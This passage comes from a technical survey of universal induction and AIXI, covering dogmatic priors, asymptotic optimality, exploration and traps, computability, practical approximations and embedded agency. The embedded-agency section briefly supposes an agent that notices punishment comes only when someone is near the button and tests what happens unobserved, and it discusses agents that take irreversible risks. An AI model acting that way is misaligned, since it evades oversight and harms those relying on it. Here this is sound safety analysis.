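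Agents that approximate the mixture have a related problem. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, points out that training doesn't constrain a model's predictions in situations absent from the training data, and that a planner tends to choose branches where its model is too optimistic. An optimistic error at least leads the agent to test it, but a pessimistic error about an action can last forever because the agent avoids the action that would correct it.

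### A prior that threatens every deviation

Leike and Hutter turn this asymmetry into a proof that a universal prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy. Take a computable policy π, such as always pulling the left lever, and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. Then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior is

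ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has positive weight, so ξ′ is a genuine universal mixture. Leike and Hutter call it a dogmatic prior.

While the agent follows π, both parts of the mixture assign the same probability to every observation, so the posterior weight of the threatening part stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99% when ε = 0.01. Deviating can earn reward only if the threat is false, so its value is at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099. Following π has the same value as it would under the ordinary mixture. If that value is more than 0.01, following π is the only optimal action, and the same calculation applies in the next cycle.

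Under a dogmatic prior, AIXI deviates from the policy π only if it expects almost no reward from following it. Leike and Hutter mention an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make this agent follow a policy that gets a third of the bits right, although random guessing would get half.

A small change of reference machine is enough to produce this behaviour. With ε = 0.01, a machine with the dogmatic prior can run any program for the ordinary machine if about seven bits are added to the program. A predictor would lose at most about seven extra bits over an unlimited future, but the same change can determine everything an agent ever does. AIXI therefore has no counterpart to the invariance theorem that limits the effect of the choice of machine in universal prediction.

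Someone has to build this prior on purpose, and an ordinary machine presumably has short programs that reward deviating as well as short programs that punish it. Leike and Hutter say machines that produce this prior should count as unnatural, but they have no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring short translations to and from a reference machine doesn't solve this, because someone still has to choose the reference machine.

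### Is AIXI optimal?

In 2003 Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other program could learn or solve problems significantly faster. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI as the agent with the highest expected reward, averaged over all computable environments and weighted by the universal prior. This claim follows directly from AIXI's definition, but the weights depend on the reference machine.

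Shane Legg and Hutter had used this average as a measure of intelligence. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built on one machine can score almost as low as possible when the measure uses a different machine. For any chosen margin, there is also a machine on which a policy of doing nothing scores within that margin of the maximum.

AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property. For any two different policies, there is a history after which they act differently. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the first policy's action and 0 forever for the second's. The second policy does worse in that environment, so it cannot do at least as well as the first in every environment.

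Asymptotic optimality is a more demanding standard. It compares the value of the agent's policy at each point with the best value still attainable from there. Strong asymptotic optimality requires this gap to go to zero with probability 1 in every environment of the class. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only the average gap over time to go to zero, so the agent may keep exploring as long as it does so less and less often. Neither standard refers to the prior, so choosing a dogmatic machine does not automatically satisfy them.

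AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal. Tor Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) reports that Hutter had conjectured that it was, and that Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010. Orseau proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is weakly optimal in all computable environments, so AIXI's failure isn't limited to unusual reference machines.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a simple example with an unremarkable prior. One button always gives a reward of 1/2. A second button either always gives 0 or switches from 0 to 1 at some unknown cycle and stays there. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second button never switching and spreads the rest over the possible switching cycles, with more on the early ones. Each cycle's reward counts 0.9 times as much as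 the previous cycle's. At the start, trying the second button once is worth 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from the first. But if the agent tries it in cycle 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never switches rises to 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.455. The agent then never presses the second button again, even if that button starts giving 1 in cycle 101.

This is the right decision given the agent's own probabilities. The example shows that maximising expected reward is a different aim from eventually finding the best policy, and someone who wants an agent that eventually finds the best policy has to add something to AIXI.

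### Making the agent explore

The simplest way to add exploration, taking an occasional random action, doesn't work in general. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent that explores with probability 1/t in cycle t can miss a feature of the environment that appears at ever longer intervals. Some discoveries also require a long series of coordinated actions, which single random actions seldom produce. Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 agent therefore explores in bursts, and it is weakly optimal in deterministic computable environments.

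A more selective method uses a knowledge-seeking agent, which maximises expected information gain instead of reward. Information gain is how far the agent's posterior over environments moves. The agent can't predict which way its beliefs will change, because it would then change them immediately, but it can predict that an experiment will probably change them.

Lattimore's BayesExp normally acts like AIXI but switches to knowledge-seeking whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time. If the prior has finite entropy, the total information to be gained is finite, so these phases become rarer. BayesExp is weakly optimal if its planning horizon grows more slowly than the time it has been running.

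Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between uncertain options, doesn't calculate information gain. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) analyses a version in which the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior. The agent follows the best policy for that environment for long enough to cover most of the rewards that count towards its objective, and then draws again. In the lever example with Trap, it would draw Rich with probability 1/3 and pull the right lever.

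Thompson sampling works because the true environment never loses all its weight, so the agent keeps returning to the policy that is best in that environment. The agent also eventually samples any false model that predicts something better, and then tests the prediction. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value goes to zero. They left open whether the agent is weakly optimal, though Cohen and colleagues later describe it as such. It is not strongly optimal, because it can make the same bad commitment infinitely often, at increasingly long intervals.

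Exploring this way can sacrifice a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues describe a row of levers in which the first gives a reward of 1 − ε, one unknown lever among n others gives 1, and the rest give 0. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, a Bayesian agent sensibly stays with the first lever and forgoes about 1 unit of reward over 1,000 pulls. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers on average before it finds the best one, and forgoes about 500 units.

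Strong optimality is also possible, at least for agents that discount rewards at a constant rate. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that Inq, an agent whose probability of exploring depends on the information it expects to gain over various lengths of time, is strongly optimal. The 2011 paper had ruled out strong optimality only for agents that never act at random.

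### Mistakes that cannot be undone

All these repairs remove AIXI's excessive caution by making the agent test possibilities it considers bad bets. In the Trap example, Thompson sampling will eventually pull the right lever, which doubles the agent's reward if the environment is Rich and ends all reward if it is Trap. Even in Trap, the agent counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better from then on. By the agent's own probabilities, its expected long-run reward is 1/3 per cycle, while AIXI gets 1/2 by staying with the left lever.

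Cohen and colleagues prove that this danger is general. If no course of action in the true environment brings nearly maximal reward forever, then for any event, a strongly optimal agent either causes it or eventually loses every recognisable opportunity to do so. This includes the agent's own destruction. An agent that can no longer destroy itself by any means has presumably lost most of its other abilities too, so Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitated.

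The proof begins with an agent that tries some plan a finite number of times and then gives up. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has observed, but in which one more attempt would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that must eventually do well in every computable environment therefore has to keep trying the plan. If each attempt has at least a fixed positive chance of destroying the agent, the probability that it survives them all is zero.

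One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful, but he thought it unlikely and never tested it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump.

Theorists often avoid the problem by assuming that every mistake is reversible. Leike and colleagues show that, under a condition of this kind and with suitable discounting, Thompson sampling's average loss per cycle, compared with following the best policy from the start, goes to zero. The assumption may be reasonable for a game that restarts, but it excludes the irreversible mistakes that matter for safety.

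Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When it expects to learn enough, it lets a mentor choose the action. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, and Mentee is only as safe as its mentor. But it seems a more sensible goal in a world with traps, where an agent has to learn what is dangerous from someone who already knows.

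### A universal agent without an environment model

Until 2026, every agent with a proof of optimality in such general settings modelled its environment. That February, Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, introduced AIQI, which has such a proof but applies universal induction to return-predictors instead of environments. A return is the discounted total of the rewards over the next H cycles, and a return-predictor gives the probability of each possible return for any history and next action. AIQI averages these predictors by posterior weight, as AIXI averages environments. It picks an action at random with a small fixed probability τ, and otherwise picks the action with the highest expected return.

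This requires no simulation of the future, but the agent learns an action's return only H cycles later. Kim and Lee handle the delay by inserting past returns into the history at intervals of at least H cycles. They keep a separate mixture for each possible offset, so that one of them can always make a prediction.

For any tolerance, however small, suitable settings provably bring AIQI's value within that tolerance of the best attainable value in the long run, with probability 1. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, one random choice in every thousand cycles is enough. Because the rate of random choices never falls, every short sequence of actions keeps some minimum probability. If the agent's predictions about alternative actions stayed badly wrong, its predictions of what it actually observes would therefore be wrong too. The proof uses this to get around the limits of on-policy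 convergence.

The theorem also assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include the correct return-predictor. Which predictor is correct depends on AIQI's future actions, which in turn depend on its hypotheses. Kim and Lee point to a known mathematical construction that makes this circular dependence consistent. AIXI avoids this problem because its models describe only what is outside it.

AIQI is also worse than AIXI at learning from another agent's experience. If any policy can learn to act optimally from records of another agent's behaviour, AIXI can too. Kim and Lee show that AIQI sometimes cannot, because it learns the returns that followed when the other agent made the later choices. For example, it might learn from a novice driver's records that motorways lead to poor results, even though it could have driven on them well itself. Its constant random exploration is also no safer than the other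 repairs, because it will eventually try any short sequence of actions that stays available.

Kim and Lee conclude that an agent can be asymptotically optimal without an explicit model of the world. But such a model is useful for work on values, because a designer who wants an agent to care about living tomato plants can at least hope to find the plants represented in it. AIQI's hypotheses predict only total reward, so they need to represent a plant or a grower only as far as that improves the prediction.

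## If universal induction cannot be computed, what can approximations learn?

AIXI and AIQI both average over infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, so nobody can run either agent as defined. A working version must replace the full mixture with a computable approximation, which will miss some patterns.

### No program learns every computable pattern

Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Putnam thought that an inductive method should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable. Sterkenburg shows that no method can do both, using the construction sketched earlier. We run the predictor p on the sequence so far, add a bit that p gives a probability of 1/2 or less (0 if there is a tie), and repeat. If p is computable, then so is the resulting sequence, so p fails on a computable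 sequence.

For example, Laplace's rule of succession predicts a 1 with probability (number of 1s + 1) / (number of bits + 2). At the start, both bits have probability 1/2, so we write 0. The rule then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so we write 1. Both probabilities return to 1/2, and we write 0 again. The result is the simple pattern 010101…. Laplace's rule has a log loss of at least one bit at every step, while a program that prints 01 repeatedly has zero loss.

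We could add that program to the predictor, but the improved predictor is also computable, so it fails on some other sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues note that adding many such programs greatly increases the computing time and still leaves sequences on which the regret is infinite.

Longer predictors can do better, however. The program for the sequence that p fails to learn consists of p and a few extra instructions, so a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to a million bits must be roughly a million bits long itself. Laplace's rule is very short and fails on a very simple sequence, while a large predictor may fail only on sequences that take many bits to describe.

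### Predictions that settle only in the limit

A mixture of all computable probability measures is easy to define mathematically. But no program can list all of these measures and nothing else, because it would have to separate the programs that always give an answer from those that sometimes run forever.

The same difficulty arises with functions on whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that always return an answer, as f₁, f₂ and so on. Define g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. Then g is computable and always returns an answer, but it differs from every function in the list. If we also allow functions that sometimes run forever, the contradiction disappears. Now g is fₖ for some k, and g(k) = g(k) + 1 only means that g never returns an answer for k.

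Levin's semimeasures seem to escape Putnam's argument in the same way. They are semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate their values from below. To approximate M(x), one runs more and more programs for longer and longer, and adds a program's weight once its output begins with x. The estimate never falls, and it approaches M(x).

But a prediction is a ratio, M(x1) / M(x), and a ratio can rise or fall as both of its numbers rise. Suppose the programs found so far put M(x1) at 0.03 and M(x) at 0.04, so the estimated probability of a 1 is 0.75. Then a program with weight 0.02 prints x followed by 0, and the estimate falls to 0.5. Another with weight 0.04 prints x followed by 1, and the estimate rises to 0.7. The estimates do converge, but we can never tell how close they are. Mathematicians call such a quantity limit computable.

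Sterkenburg proves that the predictions cannot be approximated from below. If they could be, we could build a sequence by writing 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 rose above 1/2. This must happen eventually, because the predictor learns the sequence of all 1s. Since the estimate can only rise, the true prediction is also above 1/2, and we write a 0. Repeating this gives a computable sequence on which the predictor is wrong infinitely often, which contradicts the fact that universal induction learns every computable sequence.

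Limit computability doesn't give us a usable universal method either. A forecaster has to stop calculating and issue a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can make that decision, the forecaster cannot carry out the method.

### How far AIXI is from being computable

An agent must also compare the values of its actions, which can make the problem harder. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places the agent in a hierarchy of problems, with computable ones at level 1 and limit-computable ones at level 2. With a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any program will stop, a machine could solve the level 2 problems exactly. Each higher level requires a halting oracle for the machines of the level below.

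| Agent | Level for choosing the best action | Level for choosing an action within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its computable environment | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with an infinite future, original definition of value | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI with an infinite future, recursive definition of value | 3 | 2 |

These levels are upper bounds. Leike and Hutter also prove that, for some reference machine, no version of AIXI in the table is computable. They show that even the near-optimal version is not limit computable with an infinite future and the original definition of value.

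Ties are one source of difficulty. If two actions have exactly the same value, either will do, but the agent's estimates of their values may keep crossing, so that it switches between them forever. This can happen even when the agent knows its environment. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best can avoid the problem by switching only when another action looks better by at least ε/2. Once the estimates are accurate enough, each switch brings a real improvement, so the switching must stop.

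The other difficulty is that the original definition of value counts only futures in which the environment never stops producing observations. The recursive definition instead adds up expected reward cycle by cycle, so a program that stops contributes no further reward.

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary machine could approximate it and it could not guide practical research. The near-optimal version of AIXI with the recursive definition meets this standard. Someone could stop a program for it at any time and get a provisional action, but would not know how good that action was.

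### Is an unreachable ideal still useful?

Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method, even in theory. A universal method would have to do nearly as well as any possible method. If we count only computable predictors, the mixture that competes with all of them is not itself computable. The class does contain a universal member if we widen it to include predictors derived from semicomputable semimeasures, but this is an odd definition of a possible method, since nobody can carry out these predictions.

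A defender might call universal induction the best compromise between Putnam's two requirements, but Sterkenburg replies that it could equally be called unsatisfactory on both. If we drop computability and ask only for a predictor that learns every computable source, the plain mixture of computable measures is enough. Its probabilities also add up to 1, so Levin's semimeasures seem unnecessary.

Ebtekar and colleagues use their ideal as a baseline for studying real systems. They also suggest that a general-purpose system could aim for a similar limit on regret against specialised predictors that use far less computing power. *From AGI to ASI* treats AIXI as an upper bound on machine intelligence. Known algorithms approach it as computing power grows, but the brute-force ones need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. That report compares the theory with thermodynamics, which does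 not specify how to build a modern engine.

This seems a reasonable use for an ideal, even one that nobody could follow as a method. But we can learn little about a particular approximation from a bound on the best possible performance. To evaluate the approximation, we need to know which hypotheses it covers and how large its errors can be.

### An exact mixture over a small class

One approximation keeps the Bayesian calculation exact but drops most of the hypotheses. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues used it to build a working agent, usually called Monte Carlo AIXI. The agent replaces the mixture over all programs with context-tree weighting, a method from data compression that predicts each bit from the last few.

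A context tree specifies which recent bits matter. One tree ignores the past, another looks at the last bit, and a third also looks at the bit before it, but only if the last bit was a 1. With a memory of one bit, there are two possible trees. Each extra bit of memory squares the number of trees and adds one, giving 5, 26, 677 and then 458,330. A calculation over all of them would soon become impossible, but context-tree weighting shares the work through a recursive formula. At each point s where a tree could branch,

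P(s) = ½ × P_count(s) + ½ × P(0s) × P(1s).

P_count(s) estimates the probability of the bits that followed the context s from the numbers of 0s and 1s among them, assuming that earlier bits make no further difference. The other term covers every tree that also uses the bit before s. At the maximum depth, only the P_count(s) term remains. A new bit changes values along only one path, so an update with a memory of 20 bits involves 21 nodes. Trees with more branches start with less weight, so the method favors simpler trees.

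The 2011 agent applied this to observations and rewards, and treated its own actions as part of the context. It planned with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a sample of possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones, whereas AIXI examines every possible future. Without being given the rules, it learned to play tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze.

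The dominance argument applies exactly to this mixture, so its regret against any tree in the class is bounded by that tree's prior weight and the extra loss from estimating the tree's probabilities. The guarantee does not cover patterns outside the class. For example, a very short program can print one 1, then two 0s, then one 1, then three 0s, and so on, but no tree of fixed depth can predict where a run of 0s ends once the runs are longer than its depth.

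### Networks trained on the outputs of random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to keep the wide range of hypotheses and use a neural network to approximate the calculation. Their method uses the coin-tossing definition of the universal prior. When random bits are run as programs, the outputs appear with the probabilities that the prior gives them. A network can be trained to predict the next symbol from these outputs alone, without access to the programs. Given enough outputs, its average log loss is lowest when its predictions match the prior's.

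Since some programs run forever, the researchers limited program length, running time and output length. The limited prior is computable and approaches the full one as the limits rise. Universality does not require uniform sampling, so they could also sample some programs more often. In their programming language, non-uniform sampling produced 137 times as many interesting programs.

The language, BrainPhoque, has seven instructions. Each program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and could print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. The researchers trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes. These included transformers, the design behind most language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Each network trained on 64 million sequences, in 500,000 batches of 128.

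Larger networks predicted the outputs better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. The researchers couldn't compare the networks with universal induction directly because it can't be computed, so they calculated an upper bound on its loss from shortened versions of the programs that had generated the data. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound. However, the bound is loose, so the result doesn't show how close they came to universal induction.

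In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks on data from random context trees, which allowed an exact comparison with context-tree weighting, the Bayesian mixture that is the best possible predictor for such data. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched it. A network can therefore learn to imitate a Bayesian mixture very closely without having Bayes' rule programmed into it.

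Networks trained on random programs also transferred some of what they had learned to other tasks. The transformers became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and the LSTMs transferred best to the context-tree data. But the transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols after training on sequences of 256. The total error of universal induction, by contrast, stays bounded however long the data continue.

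The convergence proof assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent the prior, and training that finds the right parameters. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the last two assumptions unrealistic and say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal. Ebtekar and colleagues also apply their counting argument here, concluding that the training data alone cannot explain success on new sequences and that biases in the network's design and training must explain part of it.

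According to Ebtekar and colleagues, two projects extended the approach in 2026. Cowsik and colleagues train the generator of random programs together with the network. Shaw and colleagues train a network to approximate the minimum description length principle, which selects the explanation that compresses the data best instead of averaging over all explanations.

### A tiny average error can hide a large one

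Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask which guarantees survive when a trained predictor is only nearly as good as the ideal mixture. Let η be the predictor's total expected extra log loss on data drawn from the mixture. For an environment μ with prior weight w, the limit on total squared error becomes proportional to

log₂(1/w) + η/w.

The first term is the usual upper bound, which equals K(μ) when w = 2^(−K(μ)). The second term comes from the approximation, and it doubles with each extra bit in the environment's description.

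Suppose the mixture gives a certain opening string a probability of 2^(−20), or about one in a million. A predictor could match the mixture everywhere except after this string, where it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each of the next 10,485 bits. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit of loss, but under the mixture the string occurs only about once in a million times. The extra loss, averaged over the mixture, therefore totals at most 0.01 bits.

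Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of about 2^(−20) and prints one fixed sequence that begins with this string. The ideal mixture's summed squared error would be at most about 14. The predictor makes all 10,485 bad predictions, and its summed squared error is at least 5,242. Li and Teng prove that errors of this order are possible for infinitely many environments, so no better general limit exists.

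The average case is much better. If environments were drawn from the prior, the expected extra squared error would be at most η ln 2, or about 0.007 in this example. A benchmark that averages over many tasks could therefore show almost no difference between the two predictors.

Approximation also makes the choice of reference machine more important. With exact induction, a c-bit interpreter adds at most c bits of loss. For an approximate predictor, Li and Teng's average guarantee includes a term of order 4^c × η when the test environments follow another machine's prior. If the interpreter is 10 bits long, 4^c is about a million.

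As a remedy, they suggest training more on rare but important tasks. If a family of tasks makes up a fraction λ of the training data, the approximation term for that family is of order η/λ. Raising the family's share from one in a million to one in a hundred reduces this term by a factor of 10,000.

The greenhouse agent can therefore misjudge the grower in a second way, even about the actions the agent takes. With exact universal induction, the length of a description of the grower's behaviour would limit the agent's total prediction error. That limit does not apply to an approximation unless its training gave enough weight to the situations it meets.

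### Do language models approximate universal induction?

A language model also learns by reducing its log loss on sequences from many different sources. With perfect training, it would predict as a Bayesian mixture over those sources and would infer from the earlier part of a text which source produced it. *From AGI to ASI* therefore suggests that training a very large model on internet text can be seen as approximating universal compression with limited resources. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that language models' ability to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt may be a sign of such an approximation. They add that human text suits human tasks better than the output of random programs does.

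The prior in this argument comes from the training data. The guarantee that carries over is relative to that prior, so it may be very weak even for a task with a short program if nothing like that task appeared in training.

Some evidence also suggests that networks favour simple functions before they see any data. Sterkenburg describes a 2025 experiment in which Chris Mingard and colleagues gave random parameters to networks that compute functions of yes-or-no inputs. Simpler functions, as measured by a standard compression algorithm, appeared exponentially more often. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible parameter settings compute functions that a narrow network can also compute. They think frontier systems roughly approximate universal induction, but say it is not yet known whether the bias towards simple functions extends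 to all short programs.

Sterkenburg is sceptical of the comparison. The experiment usefully shows that a particular kind of network is biased towards what a particular algorithm compresses well. But calling this bias a stand-in for "the" universal prior doesn't explain why it suits real data. Sterkenburg would rather ask which data suit a network's bias.

The evidence supports a modest version of the claim. Networks are biased towards some kinds of simplicity, and they can adapt to a sequence much as a Bayesian mixture would. The evidence doesn't show that a language model gives useful weight to every short program, and by Putnam's argument, no fixed model can learn every computable sequence. *From AGI to ASI* calls its case neither complete nor conclusive, and notes that current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning. It also points out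 that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is between AIXI and a network's design and training method, or between a trained model and an AIXI that has seen the same data.

### A link to the geometry of neural networks

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect program length with a measure of simplicity used for neural networks. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameter settings make the same predictions. For n independent data points, a Bayesian average over all the parameter settings has a total log loss of about

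nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss of the best setting on those data and logarithms are natural. The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly predictions get worse as the parameters move away from the best settings. In an ordinary statistical model it is half the number of parameters, and in a model with redundant parameters it can be much smaller. With ten parameters and a million data points, the second term is about 69 in an ordinary model, but only about 28 if redundancy reduces λ from 5 to 2.

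Troiani and Murfet describe a single program that uses random bits to choose parameters ever more precisely while it generates data from them. The probability that it gives to any data set is within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian average. Since this program is one of those in the universal mixture, dominance implies that the mixture's total log loss is at most nL + λ log n plus a constant. (The full formula also has a small correction in log log n.)

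So the universal prior can exploit redundancy in a network's parameters as well as short descriptions of the data. But the result is an upper bound, so some other program may predict the same data much better. It also concerns an exact Bayesian average over parameters, whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts one set of parameters step by step. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent finds the same simple solutions.

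### Agents that write their own environment models

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that, like AIXI, represents its environment with programs, but gets them from a language model. Schema, the software around the language model, was designed for games whose rules and goals the agent has to discover by playing.

The language model writes a program that identifies the objects on the screen and predicts the result of each action. Schema runs the program on the entire history and reports every wrong prediction, so that the language model can correct the program. The agent then uses the program to search for a plan without using any moves in the game. As it carries out the plan, Schema compares each prediction with what happens and cancels the remaining moves at the first mismatch.

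On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, Schema with Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on a measure that combines levels completed with efficiency relative to first-time human players. The same model scored 58.7% in Claude Code, where it could keep notes and run code. Schema completed all 25 games and used 57% as many actions as the human baseline, while Claude Code completed 14 games. On the 21 public games of DiG-bench, which test the discovery of hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort won 19 with Schema and 11 without it.

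Zeng and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten ARC-AGI-3 games that took people the most actions. The full system scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with a prose description reduced the score to 58.8%, and removing the check against past observations reduced it to 62.3%. In one game without that check, a revision improved predictions for the current level but reduced agreement with the whole history from 97.7% to 65.2%. Removing the comparison during play lowered the score most, to 52.4%. In one case, the agent wrongly assumed that it could reuse refuelling stations and continued for 42 actions after the first mismatch, until it ran out of energy.

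Schema's results show that programs can be very effective environment models for an agent that can actually run. But Schema has none of the guarantees of a universal mixture. It works from one current program instead of a weighted collection, and the programs it considers depend on what the language model proposes. Trying every short program would be as slow as guessing the code of the 20-bit lock. Schema avoids most of this search because the language model is already good at guessing how games work, but no theorem establishes how far that ability extends.

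Models that agree with the past can also make different predictions about an action the agent has not tried. In the lever example with Trap, AIXI keeps both models and weighs the danger, while an agent with only Rich as its current model would pull the right lever. If Trap were true, the agent would correct its model only after the machine had broken.

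## Can a universal learner model a world that contains itself?

In the lever example with Trap, a wrong pull breaks the machine that gives the rewards but cannot break the agent, because Hutter's set-up puts the agent outside its environment and lets the two exchange only actions and observations. A real agent runs on hardware that is part of the world it is learning about, and that world may also contain other agents of the same kind.

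### An agent outside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. His mind is large enough to hold every game he might be playing, and nothing in the game can change how he thinks. The paper calls such agents dualistic. It contrasts Alexei with Emmy, an "embedded" agent who lives inside the environment she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same material as everything around her, so the world can damage her and she can alter herself.

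*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game that the dualistic picture cannot capture. A box holds ten prizes. The agent can take one, or it can do a very long calculation that cracks the box open and lets it take all ten. But the box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent's computer gets too hot. The reward therefore depends on how the agent reaches its decision as well as on the decision itself. An environment model in AIXI's mixture receives only the agent's actions. To work out the heat, it would have to repeat the agent's calculations, and no program can repeat AIXI's.

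### The anvil

The best-known example of the problem is an agent that drops an anvil on its own computer. Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) discusses it in a dialogue between a critic and a fictional defender of AIXI. AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will choose every future action by the same rule, from a complete and accurate history. No observation can change that assumption, because it is part of the formula and not one of the hypotheses. Bensinger suggests that an agent that notices dirt on its camera lens might expect to see better after smashing the camera.

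AIXI can represent some of the effects of damage. Its mixture includes programs that stop producing output, so it can consider that its observations might end. It can also learn that commands to its right arm do nothing after a magnet has touched a certain fuse. But it has no hypothesis in which the magnet changes how AIXI makes decisions, and the closest it can get is a model in which its body stops responding to commands.

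Xia first proposes giving AIXI a scanner that reads its own transistors. AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's output, but its formula would still assume that its memories were intact, whatever the scanner showed. Xia then proposes training the agent by reducing its reward whenever it starts to lift an anvil. Because universal induction generalises well, Xia expects that an agent that has learned about eight dangers should recognise a ninth.

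Bensinger has three objections to this. The agent learns what its trainers consider dangerous, so it has no reason to avoid a danger they would overlook. A few small punishments near a cliff don't rule out a large reward at the bottom, so the agent may think it's worth jumping to find out. Finally, the agent may notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and test what happens when nobody is there.

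Other defenders reply that any learner, including a person, can make a fatal mistake before it has the evidence to avoid it. The lever example with Trap showed this. But AIXI's mistake about the anvil has a further cause. Someone who sees a blow to the head leave another person confused can conclude that a similar blow would confuse them too. AIXI could learn the same fact about other people, and even that its own body is fragile, but it could not conclude that a blow would impair its own reasoning. Training may make accidents rare without correcting that error.

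### Naturalized induction

Bensinger's series *Naturalized Induction* is named after the proposed alternative, a theory of induction for reasoners that are physical parts of the world. Soares asks what such a theory would have to specify. Solomonoff's version of the problem specifies a set of possible environments, a way to score predictions, and a weighting that favours simple environments. It is unclear what should replace any of these.

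Most programs do not contain the agent, so they presumably should not count as possible worlds, but nobody has satisfactorily defined what it means for a program to contain an algorithm. The set of possible worlds must also include the real one, whatever physicists discover later. Scoring is difficult because the environment can alter the agent, and the agent can build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict. A preference for simplicity is also hard to define until someone has specified the set of worlds it applies to.

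Limiting the size and running time of the hypotheses doesn't help. Suppose a learner tries all roughly one million 20-bit programs and runs each for up to 1,000 steps per observation. The learner needs about a billion steps per observation. Any program that simulates a world containing this learner needs at least as many, which is a million times the limit. As Soares points out, such a learner assigns zero probability to its own existence. An embedded agent has to reason about worlds that it cannot compute, and Soares notes there is no satisfactory theory of how to do this.

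### The grain of truth problem

A similar difficulty arises when the agent is outside its environment but the environment contains another agent. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and no program can compute AIXI. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses, so realizability fails and the guarantees that depend on it no longer apply.

The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had already met this problem in 1993, when they studied players who repeat a game forever and learn about each other by Bayes' rule. They showed that play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, if each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth. To meet it, we need a set of strategies that also includes the best strategy for a player who is uncertain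 which strategies in the set the others are using.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each of the two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The example starts with the set of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. This set contains the best response for a player who is unsure which of its strategies the other is using. If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may lie outside it. Larger sets usually have the same problem, because a Bayesian agent typically has to be more powerful than anything in its hypotheses.

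More computing power does not remove the difficulty. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano note in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) that a machine with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but generally cannot predict another machine with the same oracle.

### How a reflective oracle works

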